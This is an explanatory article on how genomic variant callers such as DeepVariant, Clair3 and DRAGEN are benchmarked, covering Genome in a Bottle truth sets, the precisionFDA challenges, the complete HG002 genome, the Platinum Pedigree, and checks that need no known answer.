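When a person lacks one CA in a run of CA repeats, there is no way to tell which one is missing. A caller might report the first CA as deleted while the truth set lists the last. Both descriptions give the same DNA sequence, yet a comparison by position would count one false call and one missed variant. A similar problem arises when one program reports two neighbouring changes as a single variant and another reports them separately.

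The usual tool for this job is hap.py, which often runs together with a matching program called vcfeval. It breaks complex entries into simpler ones and compares haplotypes, the sequences of the person's individual chromosome copies, according to *Ensilication preserves high-molecular weight native DNA for clinical long-read sequencing*, a 2026 paper on DNA storage that used it. In effect, the tool applies each list of changes to the reference genome and asks whether the resulting sequences are the same. Only then does it count true positives (TP, correct calls), false positives (FP, calls that the truth set does not support) and false negatives (FN, true variants that the caller missed):

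precision = TP / (TP + FP)  
recall = TP / (TP + FN)  
F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A caller has this same F1 if it finds 3,996,000 of a genome's 4,000,000 true variants, misses the other 4,000, and makes 2,000 false calls.

precision = 3,996,000 / 3,998,000 = 0.9995  
recall = 3,996,000 / 4,000,000 = 0.9990  
F1 = 7,992,000 / 7,998,000 = 0.99925

A caller with an F1 score of 99.925% has still made 6,000 errors in one person. With this many variants, each 0.01 percentage points missing from F1 means about 800 errors. The score also doesn't show how many errors are missed variants and how many are false calls. A caller with 6,000 missed variants and no false calls would get the same score, but the difference matters to a patient whose disease variant is among those missed.

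A call can also be partly right. In the original DeepVariant team's comparison, 1,968 of the indels the program called in one genome counted as false positives. In 95% of these cases, the truth set listed a variant at that place, but DeepVariant had the wrong genotype or the wrong inserted or deleted sequence. How serious such a mistake is depends on how the call is used. For a recessive disease, which needs two faulty copies of a gene, confusing one copy with two changes the diagnosis.

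A single score also doesn't show where the errors are. Genome in a Bottle publishes stratifications, which are files that mark regions with a particular feature, such as long runs of one letter or large duplicated segments, so that testers can score each kind of region separately. Version 2.0 had 127 of them for GRCh38. Olson and colleagues used them to compare two versions of DeepVariant, one run on Illumina reads and the other run with a program called PEPPER on nanopore reads. For single-letter variants, the overall F1 scores were nearly equal, at 99.57% and 99.64%, but in some kinds of region the two differed more than a hundredfold. The nanopore version was better in large duplications, and the Illumina version was better in short repeats. For indels, the overall scores were 99.59% for Illumina and 72.54% for nanopore.

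### The precisionFDA challenges

Developers who test their own software can choose the data, the settings and the competing tools. The US Food and Drug Administration's precisionFDA platform has run two public contests in which entrants did not have the full answers.

In 2016, teams in the first Truth Challenge called variants from short reads of HG001, whose truth set was public, and HG002, whose truth set was not yet public. DeepVariant had trained only on HG001 and won the award for single-letter variants. Poplin and colleagues later reported that DeepVariant made 4,652 errors on HG002, less than half the next best program's 9,531, but they used a newer version, run after the HG002 truth set was released. The version that entered the contest made 8,937 errors by the same count, only 6% fewer than the next best program. The developers say that they always tested DeepVariant on samples or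 variants it had not trained on, but the blind result is a safer measure of its lead.

An outside test in 2018 also gave lower figures. *Comparison of three variant callers for human whole genome sequencing* ranked DeepVariant first, but with an F1 of 0.981 for single-letter variants and 0.94 for indels, compared with 0.999 and 0.99 in the contest. The testers used their own data and the settings recommended on each program's website.

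For the second challenge, in May and June 2020, the organisers supplied reads from three technologies (Illumina, PacBio HiFi and nanopore) for HG002 and his parents, HG003 and HG004. Twenty teams submitted 64 sets of calls, and Olson and colleagues analysed the 53 whose makers agreed to describe their methods. Teams could train on HG002's new truth set, which was public. The organisers withheld the parents' new truth sets until the deadline and used them to rank the entries.

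This made the test only partly blind. An older truth set for the parents, covering the easier regions, was already public. A child also inherits half of each parent's DNA, so a team that had studied the son's truth set had indirectly seen many of his parents' variants. Olson and colleagues would have preferred unrelated people of several ancestries, but the truth sets for the Han Chinese family would have taken another year or more.

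The winners had these F1 scores, with single-letter variants and indels counted together:

| Reads | Whole benchmark region | Hard-to-align regions | MHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several technologies | 0.999 (tie: Sentieon, Roche, Google Health) | 0.994 (Roche) | 0.998 (Sentieon) |
| PacBio HiFi | 0.998 (Google Health) | 0.993 (Sentieon) | 0.995 (Sentieon) |
| Illumina | 0.997 (DRAGEN) | 0.969 (DRAGEN) | 0.992 (Seven Bridges) |
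| Nanopore | 0.965 (UC Santa Cruz and Google Health) | 0.983 (UC Santa Cruz and Google Health) | 0.972 (Wang Genomics Lab) |

For Illumina reads, even the winning entry's error rate (1 minus F1) was ten times higher in hard-to-align regions than overall. A read of 150 letters often fits equally well in two copies of a duplicated segment, whereas a read of 15,000 letters usually extends into unique sequence on one side. Nanopore entries appear to do better in hard-to-align regions than overall, mostly because nanopore reads were weakest on long runs of a single letter, and the truth set for these regions leaves out runs of more than ten.

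The best long-read entries used deep learning, but both winners on Illumina data, DRAGEN (Illumina's own software) and Seven Bridges, used statistical callers. Their advantage came from a graph reference, which adds known alternative sequences from many people to GRCh38. A read that contains a common variant can then match one of these sequences, so it is less likely to be aligned to the wrong place.

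Olson and colleagues also looked for overfitting, which occurs when a model fits its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. They divided each entry's error rate on the parents, whose answers were hidden, by its error rate on the son. The Illumina entries had a median ratio of 1.06. The most accurate callers, which used machine learning on PacBio reads or on several technologies, had higher ratios, so some overfitting is likely. But the ratio is a rough measure because the three people's data differed. The nanopore entries, for example, did better on the parents than on the son, probably because the parents' DNA had 85-fold coverage and the son's had only 47-fold.

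Olson and colleagues rescored the winning calls from 2016 against version 4.2 of the truth set. The calls were the same, but error rates for single-letter variants rose by as much as ten times, so scores from different versions of a truth set can't be compared.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

A Canadian test is a good guide to current performance because its team did not develop the callers. Galvez, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking of Oxford Nanopore whole genome sequencing*, sent HG002 cells to sequencing centres in Vancouver, Toronto and Montreal. Each centre extracted the DNA and sequenced it on its own nanopore machine. The team called variants in those reads with Clair3, a deep-learning caller, and in Illumina reads of the same cell line with DeepVariant 1.9. Their truth set came from the complete HG002 assembly, which covers more of the difficult sequence than version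 4.2.1 does.

Other recent figures come from developers testing their own tools. *CBIcall* presents a pipeline that its developers tested on the Ashkenazi family with version 4.2.1. *Leveraging ONT move table values for signal aware variant calling* introduces Clair3 v2 for nanopore reads and reports a test on chromosome 20 of HG003, which the developers had kept out of training.

| Test | Genome | Reads and caller | F1, single-letter variants | F1, indels |
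|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galvez and colleagues | HG002 | Illumina, 46-fold, DeepVariant 1.9 | 99.13% | about 96.7% |
| Galvez and colleagues | HG002 | Nanopore, 43- to 46-fold, Clair3 | 98.83% to 99.00% | about 76% |
| *CBIcall* | HG002, HG003, HG004 | About 31-fold, CBIcall pipeline | 99.12% to 99.15% | 98.52% to 98.60% |
| *Leveraging ONT move table values* | HG003, chromosome 20 | Nanopore, 50-fold, Clair3 v2 | above 99% | 88.7% |

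The rows can't be ranked against each other because the truth sets and regions differ. Callers detect single-letter variants accurately in both kinds of reads, but they are less reliable for indels in nanopore reads. In the Canadian data, Clair3 found only about two-thirds of the true indels, and the gap to Illumina was widest in runs of more than 12 identical letters. Within protein-coding regions, nanopore did better than Illumina on single-letter variants, reversing the overall order, with an F1 of 99.1% to 99.5% compared with 96.5%. A laboratory that studies only genes could easily choose the wrong technology if it relied on the overall score.

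Filtering can also do more harm than the caller's own errors. The CBIcall figures above include all calls. When the team kept only the calls that passed the pipeline's quality filter, F1 for single-letter variants dropped to 94.9%. A filter can only remove calls, so it must have discarded many correct ones.

Even an outside test may overstate a caller's accuracy if the caller was trained on the test genome. Google had collected reads from HG002 to train DeepVariant 1.8, so version 1.9, which the Canadian team used, had probably been trained on this genome too. Only seven people have benchmark genomes, and developers are eager for training data, so few of these genomes have been kept out of training.

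The newest development from Google and UC Santa Cruz is pangenome-aware DeepVariant, which Asri and colleagues presented in June 2025. A pangenome is a collection of many people's genomes that serves as a reference in place of a single sequence. Theirs contains 88 haplotypes, two from each of 44 people of diverse backgrounds. The candidate search is unchanged, but the image is twice as tall, with the patient's reads in one half and the same stretch of DNA from the 88 haplotypes in the other. A doubtful difference is more likely to be real if it also occurs in several of these haplotypes, and the network can use that information.

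The developers tested it on HG002 with the truth set from the complete assembly. On Illumina reads aligned with a standard program, ordinary DeepVariant made 125,309 errors and the new version made 119,050, or 5% fewer. The ordinary version's precision of 99.32% and recall of 97.91%, for both variant types together, fit the Canadian results well. The best combination used short reads from another manufacturer, Element Biosciences, and an alignment program that also relies on the pangenome. It made 56,347 errors, compared with 73,745 for DRAGEN, but DRAGEN ran on Illumina reads, so this doesn't compare the software alone. On a second genome, HG001, with a family-based truth set, the new version made only 1% to 3% fewer errors than DRAGEN.

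Asri and colleagues' headline figure is larger, at up to 25.5% fewer errors than ordinary DeepVariant. It comes from HG003, whose genome they had kept out of training, scored against version 4.2.1 of the truth set. Testing on an unseen person is better, but part of the difference between 5% and 25.5% probably comes from the truth set. When they restricted the HG002 comparison to regions that version 4.2.1 also covers, the improvement on Illumina reads rose from 5% to between 11% and 14%. Both versions of DeepVariant fail often in the hardest regions, so leaving those regions out makes the same improvement look larger.

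The pangenome also introduces errors. With the Element reads, it corrected 9,272 errors in single-letter variants and caused 5,497 new ones. Relative to the size of the segments, both corrections and new errors were most frequent in duplicated segments that are more than 99% identical. Some of the new false calls arose because a variant was common among the 88 haplotypes, so the network called it in a person who doesn't have it. Asri and colleagues expect this to add more errors for people of African ancestry, whose populations are more genetically diverse. One remedy is to select the haplotypes that most resemble the patient's reads. With 32 haplotypes chosen this way, accuracy on HG002 was nearly the same as with all 88.

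## What does a near-perfect benchmark score leave out?

An F1 of 0.999 applies only to the benchmark region. *A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics* (Hansen, Dwarshuis and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 4.2.1 of the HG002 truth set omits both sex chromosomes and 12% of the autosomes (the 22 numbered pairs). The 92% coverage given earlier is higher because it doesn't count gaps in GRCh38 itself. The omitted parts are the hardest to call. They include repeats, duplicated segments, and places where HG002 has a structural variant, a change of 50 letters or more.

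Scores have dropped whenever the consortium added such regions. *Benchmarking challenging small variants with linked and long reads*, the paper describing version 4.2.1, reports that one short-read call set missed eight times as many variants when measured against the new truth set as it did against the previous version.

Some of the missing regions matter for health. Barbitoff, Abasov and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic benchmark of state-of-the-art variant calling pipelines*, found that the benchmark regions common to all seven people contain only about 79% of the variants that ClinVar lists as pathogenic or likely pathogenic.

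Genome in a Bottle filled part of this gap with a separate truth set. Wagner, Olson and colleagues (2022), in *Curated variation benchmarks for challenging medically-relevant autosomal genes*, identified 395 genes with a possible role in disease that the main benchmark region covered poorly, and characterised 273 of them in HG002. DeepVariant, run on PacBio HiFi reads, found 99.5% of the insertions and deletions longer than 15 letters in the main truth set, but 84.9% of those in the new one.

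One of these genes is CBS. Faults in it cause homocystinuria, a disorder that can lead to blood clots and intellectual disability. The gene lies in one of GRCh38's false duplications. In CBS and two other genes with the same problem, a standard short-read pipeline found only 8% of the variants, but it found all of them once the team masked the false copies. A pipeline can miss nearly every variant in three genes with almost no drop in its genome-wide F1.

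### The complete HG002 genome

Hansen and colleagues published a far more complete answer key in *Cell* in August 2026. They built it by assembly, joining overlapping reads into chromosomes without relying on a reference genome. They had about 170-fold coverage in PacBio HiFi reads and 209-fold in very long nanopore reads. The program Verkko joined the reads, and short reads from HG002's parents showed which parent each stretch came from. The team closed the remaining gaps by hand or with pieces of other assemblies.

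The team then polished the draft in three rounds by looking for places where it conflicted with reads from several technologies. In the first two rounds, volunteers inspected random examples of the proposed corrections on a public website. The team applied a whole category of corrections if more than half of the inspected examples were right. One category of 58 regions failed this test because the draft was already correct in 25 of them. Polishing made 38,037 small corrections and replaced 210 longer stretches.

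The result, version 1.1, covers all 46 chromosomes from end to end, except for gaps in the ribosomal DNA, where hundreds of nearly identical gene copies are side by side. Counting both copies of each chromosome, it adds 701.4 million letters of autosomal sequence to what version 4.2.1 covered, as well as the X and Y chromosomes. Most of the added sequence is satellite repeats, which are short patterns repeated over very long distances, but hundreds of millions of letters are in other regions, typically duplicated segments.

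The team's checks found no errors in 99.4% of the genome, and the team excludes the rest, mostly ribosomal DNA, from scoring. That 99.4% may still contain errors the checks could not detect. The estimated error rate is one per eight million letters, or about 750 errors in the whole genome. The method used for that estimate misses certain errors, such as those in long runs of one letter.

Polishing reduced the disagreements between the new genome and the older truth set from 5,972 variants to 219 in regions where both had reliable coverage. Hansen and colleagues attribute nearly all of the 219 to the older truth set. They inspected 20 at random and found two errors in the new genome, plus one variant that may be present in only some of the cells. Another 1,015 disagreements were in duplicated segments. A sample of 20 of these suggested that the older truth set should have excluded these places,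 because HG002's sequence can't be matched reliably to GRCh38 there.

Samples of 20 are small, and some of the people involved had also built the older truth set. Still, there were only about 1,200 disagreements among nearly four million variants. Version 4.2.1 was accurate where it applied, and its main weakness was incomplete coverage.

Bias is harder to rule out, because DeepVariant helped to correct the genome now used to score it. In the first round, for example, the team drew more than 8,000 proposed corrections from places where DeepVariant made the same call from two brands of short reads. Agreement between two brands protects against errors specific to one machine, but not against a bias in DeepVariant itself. If DeepVariant misreads some pattern in every kind of data, the benchmark may now contain that mistake. The volunteers' inspections make this unlikely on a large scale, but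 any such bias would favour DeepVariant over its competitors.

### Scoring against a person's own genome

A list of variants can only describe sequence that has a counterpart in the reference genome. HG002's maternal chromosome 16 carries an extra copy of the gene DUSP22 that is absent from his paternal chromosome 16 and from GRCh38. A mutation inside the extra copy has no position in GRCh38, so no variant list based on GRCh38 can include it properly. Hansen and colleagues therefore wrote software that compares a sequence directly with HG002's own two sets of chromosomes, which they call genome benchmarking.

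They applied both methods to an earlier assembly of HG002 from the Human Pangenome Reference Consortium to see how much the usual method misses. They found 66,544 errors by direct comparison. Of these, 15,701 had no matching position in GRCh38, and another 20,338 had one but fell outside the benchmark region. That left 30,505 errors, or 46%, that they could count with a variant truth set. They used a new draft truth set derived from the complete genome, so they would probably have caught even fewer with version 4.2.1.

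A second test measured how well variant calls describe a whole genome. Its results are on a logarithmic quality scale, which sequencing laboratories use for single letters as well as for genomes:

Q = −10 × log₁₀(error rate)

Every 10 points means ten times fewer errors.

| Quality | One error in | Errors in 6 billion letters |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,000 letters | 6 million |
| 37 | 5,000 letters | 1.2 million |
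| 40 | 10,000 letters | 600,000 |
| 51 | 126,000 letters | 48,000 |
| 69 (the complete HG002 genome, as estimated) | 8 million letters | 750 |
| 100 (the project's unreached ideal) | 10 billion letters | fewer than 1 |

Hansen and colleagues called variants from HiFi reads with DeepVariant and wrote them into GRCh38 to reconstruct both copies of HG002's genome. They masked every position where DeepVariant's confidence was below a threshold, and tried four thresholds. The reconstructions covered about 93% to 94% of the real genome at a quality of 37 to 40. Oxford Nanopore's 2024 assembly, the best of five earlier ones, covered 99.94% at a quality of 51. Starting from CHM13 instead of GRCh38 raised coverage to as much as 97.8% but lowered quality to between 35 and 39, because much of the extra sequence is hard to call.

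The winning F1 score for HiFi reads in the 2020 precisionFDA contest was 0.998, which corresponds to roughly 16,000 errors in one person. A quality of 40 over 93% of the genome corresponds to about 560,000 errors. The two tests used different data and count errors differently, but most of the gap must come from sequence and larger variants that the F1 score doesn't cover.

The comparison somewhat favors assembly. Oxford Nanopore's assembly used nanopore reads, which DeepVariant did not have here, so the data may explain part of the difference. The answer key is also an assembly, and two assemblies can contain the same mistakes. Most clinical laboratories still need a list of variants, because that is what they know how to interpret. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how genome-wide quality scores relate to clinical results.

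### Have callers become tuned to HG002?

Developers train on HG002, compare new versions on it, and release the version that scores best. Olson and colleagues point out that this can fit a program to one person's genome even without machine learning, because people choose its settings by the score. They found likely overfitting in the best long-read callers of the 2020 contest, as well as one Illumina entry whose error rate was more than four times as high on HG002's parents as on HG002. Even a clean result on the parents would be weak reassurance, because they are such close relatives. Google's developers often keep HG003 out of training, but it is the genome of HG002's father.

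Some evidence suggests that high scores don't always come from memorising individual genomes. *A multi-task convolutional deep neural network for variant calling* introduced Clairvoyante, a forerunner of Clair3. When trained on HG001, Clairvoyante reached an F1 of 99.61% on HG002, slightly better than the 99.52% it reached when trained on HG002 itself. If the network had been memorising genomes, training on HG002 should have produced the higher score. Clairvoyante's developers think training on HG001 worked better because HG001 had the more accurate truth set at the time.

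Barbitoff and colleagues also tested the programs on the genomes of three Yoruba people from Nigeria and three Russians. No truth set exists for these six, so the team counted how often each program disagreed with all the others. They used this as a proxy for errors because, in the benchmark genomes, most false calls were made by only one program and most missed variants were missed by only one. The counts were about the same for the six new people as for the benchmark genomes, except with an older caller called FreeBayes. This is good evidence that no single program does far worse on unfamiliar people. It doesn't rule out that they all get worse together, as one would expect if their developers had all tuned them to the same few genomes.

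Changing the type of data can reduce accuracy more than changing the person sequenced. Barbitoff and colleagues also tested a neural-network filter for the variant caller GATK on whole-genome and exome data from the same seven people. For single-letter variants, the median F1 was 0.992 on whole genomes and 0.747 on exomes, where the pipeline retained only 64% of the real variants. The filter failed where coverage was unusually high, as it often is in exome data. DeepVariant scored 0.996 on both. A laboratory with its own instruments and preparation methods can't assume that a published score will apply to its own data, even if the score was reported honestly.

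Ancestry remains the largest gap, as none of the seven people is of African ancestry. *A population-specific reference panel for improved genotype imputation in African Americans* used HG002 to test candidate variant callers for its African American participants, because nothing closer was available. The chosen caller may well have been the right one for those participants, but the test couldn't show whether it was.

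Severe over-tuning therefore looks unlikely for established short-read callers, but the risk is greater for new long-read models. A benchmark genome from an unrelated person of African ancestry that developers had never used for training would be a much better test than any of these.

### Mutations in only some of the cells

The truth sets so far cover germline variants, which a person inherits and carries in every cell. Such a variant appears in about half of the reads or nearly all. A mutation that arises later is present only in the descendants of one cell, so it may appear in 5% of the reads or fewer. DeepVariant's standard model classifies a variant as present on neither, one or both copies of a chromosome, and none of these categories fits such a mutation. Laboratories use other callers for these mutations, and a germline F1 score doesn't measure how accurate those callers are.

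HG002's reference DNA comes from cultured white blood cells and contains some mutations of this kind. *Characterization of subclonal variants in HG002 Genome in a Bottle reference material* (Daniels, Abdulkadir and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team turned them into a truth set. They ran Strelka2, a program for finding cancer mutations, on 300-fold sequencing data from HG002 and his parents, treating him as the tumour and his parents as the healthy tissue. After they removed known inherited variants, 366,728 candidates remained, more than 98% of which appeared in too few reads. The team inspected the last 135 by eye and kept 85, all single-letter changes that appear in 5% to 30% of the reads.

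Outside groups then compared 16 sets of calls with a draft of the list. Their results led the team to loosen its filters and add 15 variants. One group also found a real mutation that the method could not have caught, because it removed variants found in the parents. The father had inherited the same variant that arose independently in his son's cells.

The truth set can expose false calls as well as missed ones. GATK's cancer caller, Mutect2, found 82 of its 85 variants when run without a healthy sample for comparison, but also reported 80,965 variants that were in neither this truth set nor the germline one. Daniels and colleagues warn against ranking programs by these results because the groups had not worked blind. With 85 variants, each one found or missed changes recall by 1.2 percentage points. The set contains no insertions or deletions and no variants in protein-coding sequence.

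The benchmark also applies strictly only to the DNA that NIST sells. Daniels and colleagues found the same mutations at different frequencies in other batches of HG002 cells, because a cell line keeps changing as it grows. This hardly matters for inherited variants, but it can determine whether a caller should find a mutation whose frequency is close to the 5% limit.

### Tumour genomes

Tumours combine such mutations with broken, fused and missing chromosomes. Genome in a Bottle's first tumour benchmark comes from HG008, a patient with pancreatic cancer who consented to the public release of the genomic data and tumour cells. *Development and extensive sequencing of a broadly-consented Genome in a Bottle* sample describes data from 17 measurement technologies. In *A complete human pancreatic cancer genome*, Wagner, Keskus and colleagues (2026) used these to assemble nearly complete genomes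 for the patient's healthy tissue and for the tumour, which has 35 chromosomes.

Comparing both genomes shows how a reference can hide mutations. Suppose GRCh38 has ten A's in a row, the patient inherited eleven, and the tumour lost one. The tumour now matches GRCh38, so a comparison with the reference finds no mutation. More often, an inherited variant makes the mutation look like something else. Of 19,181 small tumour mutations in the benchmark regions of GRCh38, 5,824 appeared to have the wrong type or size for this reason. The team also checked four sets of structural variant calls from short and long reads. All four missed the same 16 insertions and deletions in repeats, so agreement between the callers would not have revealed these errors.

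The HG008 benchmark covers mutations that the tumour line's cells inherited from their most recent common ancestor, so it does not test whether a tool can find mutations present in only a small fraction of a tumour's cells. The 85 HG002 variants test this, but only on a small scale. NIST's *Cancer Genome in a Bottle* page still described the October 2026 versions as drafts. NIST is also collecting data on a second tumour line, HG009, but it too comes from pancreatic cancer.

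Tumour cell lines also change in culture, which limits how long any truth set stays valid. *Closing the gaps, and improving somatic structural variant analysis and benchmarking* compared four samples from different sequencing centres of COLO829, a melanoma line that laboratories have long used as a standard. It found 346 structural variants that appeared in only one sample, and proposed a new truth set of 54 tumour variants that all four shared.

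## What can be checked when no true answer is known?

Most samples that laboratories sequence have no truth set, but an analyst can still test whether the results obey rules that correct results must obey. For example, a child's variants should come from the parents, and the variants in a sample shouldn't depend on the order of the reads in a file. If the results break a rule, something is wrong, but obeying it is weaker evidence that they are correct, because every check of this kind misses certain errors.

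### Inheritance in families

If a caller reports a variant in a child but in neither parent, one of the three genotypes is wrong or the child has a new mutation. Geneticists call this a Mendelian error. Real new mutations are rare. In *Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference*, Porubsky, Dashnow and colleagues (2025) estimated about 75 new single-letter mutations per child. Cells grown in culture acquire more. The test data in *Systematic evaluation of de novo mutation calling tools* for one much-studied mother, father and daughter include 48 mutations that reached the daughter through an egg or sperm, 888 that arose later in her cell line, and 1,256 false calls.

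A laboratory can compare callers on its own samples by their rates of Mendelian errors. In *Comparison of GATK and DeepVariant by trio sequencing*, the rate was 5.25% for GATK and 3.09% for DeepVariant across 77 families. Three more families included an adult who was not the child's biological parent, and the rate rose only to about 19%, so about four in five sites still passed. This is partly because strangers share many genotypes and partly because the check accepts many combinations of genotypes. If each parent has a variant on one of their two copies, the child may have it on neither, one or both, so no mistake in the child's genotype can cause a Mendelian error.

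Counting Mendelian errors also loses its value as a check when the caller itself uses the inheritance rules. *Leveraging Identity-by-Descent for Accurate Genotype Inference in Family Sequencing Data* presents Polymutt2, a caller that uses family relationships when choosing genotypes. The absence of Mendelian errors in its calls isn't evidence that they are accurate, though they may well be.

Inheritance checks can also miss errors caused by hidden duplications. If everyone has two copies of a segment that GRCh38 contains only once, and the copies differ by one letter, reads from both copies align to the same place. The caller then reports a variant on one of two chromosomes in the father, mother and child, which is consistent with the rules of inheritance. *Pangenome-based genome inference allows efficient and accurate genotyping* describes a check on 100 families that left out any family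 whose three genotypes were identical. Testing a large family is better, because if both parents really had the variant on one of their two chromosomes, each child would have a one-in-two chance of the same genotype, and eight children would all have it only once in 256 cases.

### The Platinum Pedigree

In work led by PacBio, Kronenberg, Nolan and colleagues (2025) built a truth set on this principle, described in *The Platinum Pedigree*. They used a Utah family that geneticists have studied for three decades. The filter relies on a father, a mother (the benchmark sample HG001) and their eight children. Porubsky and colleagues, who studied the same family, describe how the filter works.

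If the father's two copies of a chromosome are A and B, and the mother's are C and D, then at any position each child has either A or B and either C or D. The team used variants whose origin was clear to work out which copies each child had inherited. The list for all eight children, called an inheritance vector, changes along a chromosome only where a parent's two copies had exchanged pieces before being passed on. The team found 539 such points.

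A variant is either present or absent on each of the four parental copies, A, B, C and D, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possibilities. Each possibility fixes the genotypes of all ten people. If the variant is only on A, the father and every child who inherited A must have one copy of the variant, and the mother and the other children must have none. A caller could report 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of genotypes for ten people, and at most 16 of them fit. If, in this example, the caller also reports the variant in a child who inherited B, the combination almost certainly fits none of the 16, and the filter rejects it. The test is much weaker with a single child, because the child inherits only two of the four parental copies.

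Kronenberg and colleagues applied this filter to calls from HiFi, Illumina and nanopore reads. The resulting truth set contains more than 4.7 million single-letter variants, 767,795 indels, 537,486 tandem repeats (short patterns repeated end to end) and 24,315 structural variants. It covers 2.77 billion letters of GRCh38, against 2.51 billion for the Genome in a Bottle truth set and 2.58 billion for an earlier set from the same family. About 200 million of the letters it covers are in neither of the other two sets. Much of the gain was in duplicated segments. Porubsky and colleagues rated 85.5% of these segments as reliable, up from 25.6% in the Genome in a Bottle analysis. Diagnostics World News' *Pacific Biosciences Develops Family-Based Genomics Benchmark to Sharpen Diagnostic Accuracy* (2025) reports that, for HG001, the new set has nearly 12% more single-letter variants and almost 40%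 more indels than Genome in a Bottle version 4.2.1.

The team then retrained DeepVariant on the new truth set, which reduced its genotyping errors by about 34%. The size of the improvement depends on the answer key:

| Truth set used for scoring | Fall in errors, single-letter variants | Fall in errors, indels |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum Pedigree | about 38% | nearly 20% |
| Genome in a Bottle | about 18% | about 5% |

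The first row may make DeepVariant look better than it is, because its training labels and the test answers again share a source. The second row avoids this problem but probably understates the gain, because Genome in a Bottle leaves out many difficult regions where the old DeepVariant had the most room to improve. Justin Zook of NIST, who helped build both truth sets, told Diagnostics World News that Genome in a Bottle excludes such regions on purpose, so that nearly every conflict with it is a real error in the tool's output. He still recommends it for regulatory validation.

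Asri and colleagues have since trained pangenome-aware DeepVariant on HG001 with the pedigree's truth set. Its small lead over DRAGEN on HG001 was therefore measured on a person whose genome was in the training data.

Filtering by inheritance also discards real variants. Eberle, Fritzilas and colleagues built the earlier truth set, described in *A reference data set of 5.4 million phased human variants*, from 17 members of this family. They found 334,652 single-letter variants that several pipelines agreed on but that contradicted the inheritance pattern. Most were new mutations, mutations in the cell lines, or calls inside undetected duplications and deletions. The filter discarded the mutations even though they were real. In the duplications and deletions, the pipelines had probably all made the same mistake.

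Some errors pass the inheritance check even with eight children. If only chromosome copy A carries an extra duplicate of a segment, the resulting false variant appears in exactly those relatives who inherited A, as a true one would. The structural variants in the truth set are also less certain than the small ones. *SVUPP* compared four genotyping programs with the pedigree on nanopore reads. Where two structural variants were within 1,000 letters of each other, every program's results differed from more than 30% of the pedigree's genotypes. The programs are more likely to be wrong than the pedigree, but this comparison can't confirm that.

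### Genotype proportions in a population

Laboratories with thousands of unrelated participants can compare genotype counts with the Hardy-Weinberg proportions, a check that later helped to clear the CCR5 deletion of a reported harmful effect. The comparison readily exposes a duplication missing from the reference genome, which can make everyone appear to have a variant on one of their two copies. The variant's apparent frequency is then 50%, and the formula predicts that genotype in only half of the participants.

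A variant caller can miss many variants without disturbing Hardy-Weinberg proportions. Suppose a variant has true frequency *p*, and the caller misses each copy with probability *m*, independently of the person's other copy. The share of people recorded with two copies is then [*p*(1 − *m*)]², which is exactly the Hardy-Weinberg share for a variant of frequency *p*(1 − *m*). The data pass the check, but the variant appears rarer than it is.

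The check also has little power for rare variants, which include most variants that cause serious disease. If one in 1,000 chromosome copies carries a variant, the formula predicts that among 10,000 people, about 20 will have one copy of the variant and 0.01 will have two, so an analyst learns nothing from finding nobody with two. A departure from the formula may also reflect a real pattern rather than an error, since mixing two populations with different variant frequencies produces fewer people with one copy than the formula predicts.

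### Planted and simulated variants

Researchers can also create test data for which the true answer is known. They insert known variants into real reads, or generate artificial reads from a genome they have altered, and count how many of those variants the caller recovers. This reveals missed variants, which are otherwise hard to find, and it works for mutations too rare in the sample to be covered by any existing truth set. *Benchmarking UMI-aware and standard variant callers for low frequency ctDNA variant detection* used planted variants alongside patient samples to test callers on traces of tumour DNA in blood.

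A simulator is limited to the errors its programmers thought of. If a caller's developers also write the simulator, both programs are likely to be built on the same assumptions about how sequencing goes wrong. Outsiders often can't check for this because the simulator's code is unpublished. *Assessing the merits* reviewed 42 programs that reconstruct the groups of related cells within a tumour, and found that the code for custom simulations had been published for only 11.

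In *Verification and validation of bioinformatics software without a gold standard*, Giannoulatou, Park and colleagues (2014) tested the alignment programs BWA and Bowtie2. They corrected every mismatch in a set of aligned reads and aligned the reads again, expecting them to return to the same places. Both programs passed with simulated reads but failed with reads from a real person. In real data, a mismatch may mean that the read came from somewhere else, and "correcting" it can make another location fit equally well.

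### Shuffled labels and scrambled sequences

Austin and Korem proposed shuffling the labels as a negative control for the cancer microbe data. This catches leaks of the answer into a model's inputs or its test, but not confounding, where a model relies on something that merely accompanies the answer. In the earlier example of kidney tumours from laboratory A and lung tumours from laboratory B, a model could learn to recognise the laboratory. Shuffling also breaks the link between tumour and laboratory, so the model drops to chance and passes the control. If each laboratory handled both kinds of tumour, an analyst can instead shuffle labels within each laboratory. Any remaining accuracy above chance then comes from differences between the laboratories.

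Researchers can test a model that scores DNA sequences by scrambling a sequence and comparing the scores. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) did this with bacterial promoters, the stretches where a cell starts to copy a gene. A promoter with one damaged signal can work again if it has an extra stretch rich in A and T, but only if that stretch is upstream of the main signals. Cheng and Zhang designed promoters with this repair, along with control versions that had the same letters but the stretch in a position where it doesn't help. Five DNA language models gave the working version the higher score in 40% to 52% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. In the three models tested further, the score rose with the share of A and T in the sequence, wherever those letters were.

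With only 50 scrambled sequences, each percentage is uncertain by about 14 points, but none of the models can be much better than chance on this task. A simple scoring scheme with about 100 parameters got 98% right, but Cheng and Zhang had written the rule about positions into it, so its success shows only that the test can be solved. An ordinary accuracy test might never reveal the problem, because real promoters tend to be rich in A and T.

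### Changes that should make no difference

Software engineers use metamorphic testing when they don't know the right output but do know how two outputs should relate. They run a program, change the input in a way that should have a predictable effect, and run it again. Giannoulatou and colleagues tested BWA, Bowtie and Bowtie2 with nine such changes. The simplest was to shuffle the order of the reads, which has no biological meaning.

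BWA failed the test with reshuffled reads. When a read fitted several places equally well, BWA picked one at random, but it started its random-number generator from the same value on every run. Running the same file twice therefore gave identical results and could not expose the problem. In a reshuffled file, the same read could get a different random number and be placed elsewhere, which also changed the variants that GATK called. Removing the reads that BWA had marked as ambiguous did not fully fix the problem, and the team needed a stricter quality threshold. Bowtie and Bowtie2, which derive the random number from the read itself, passed.

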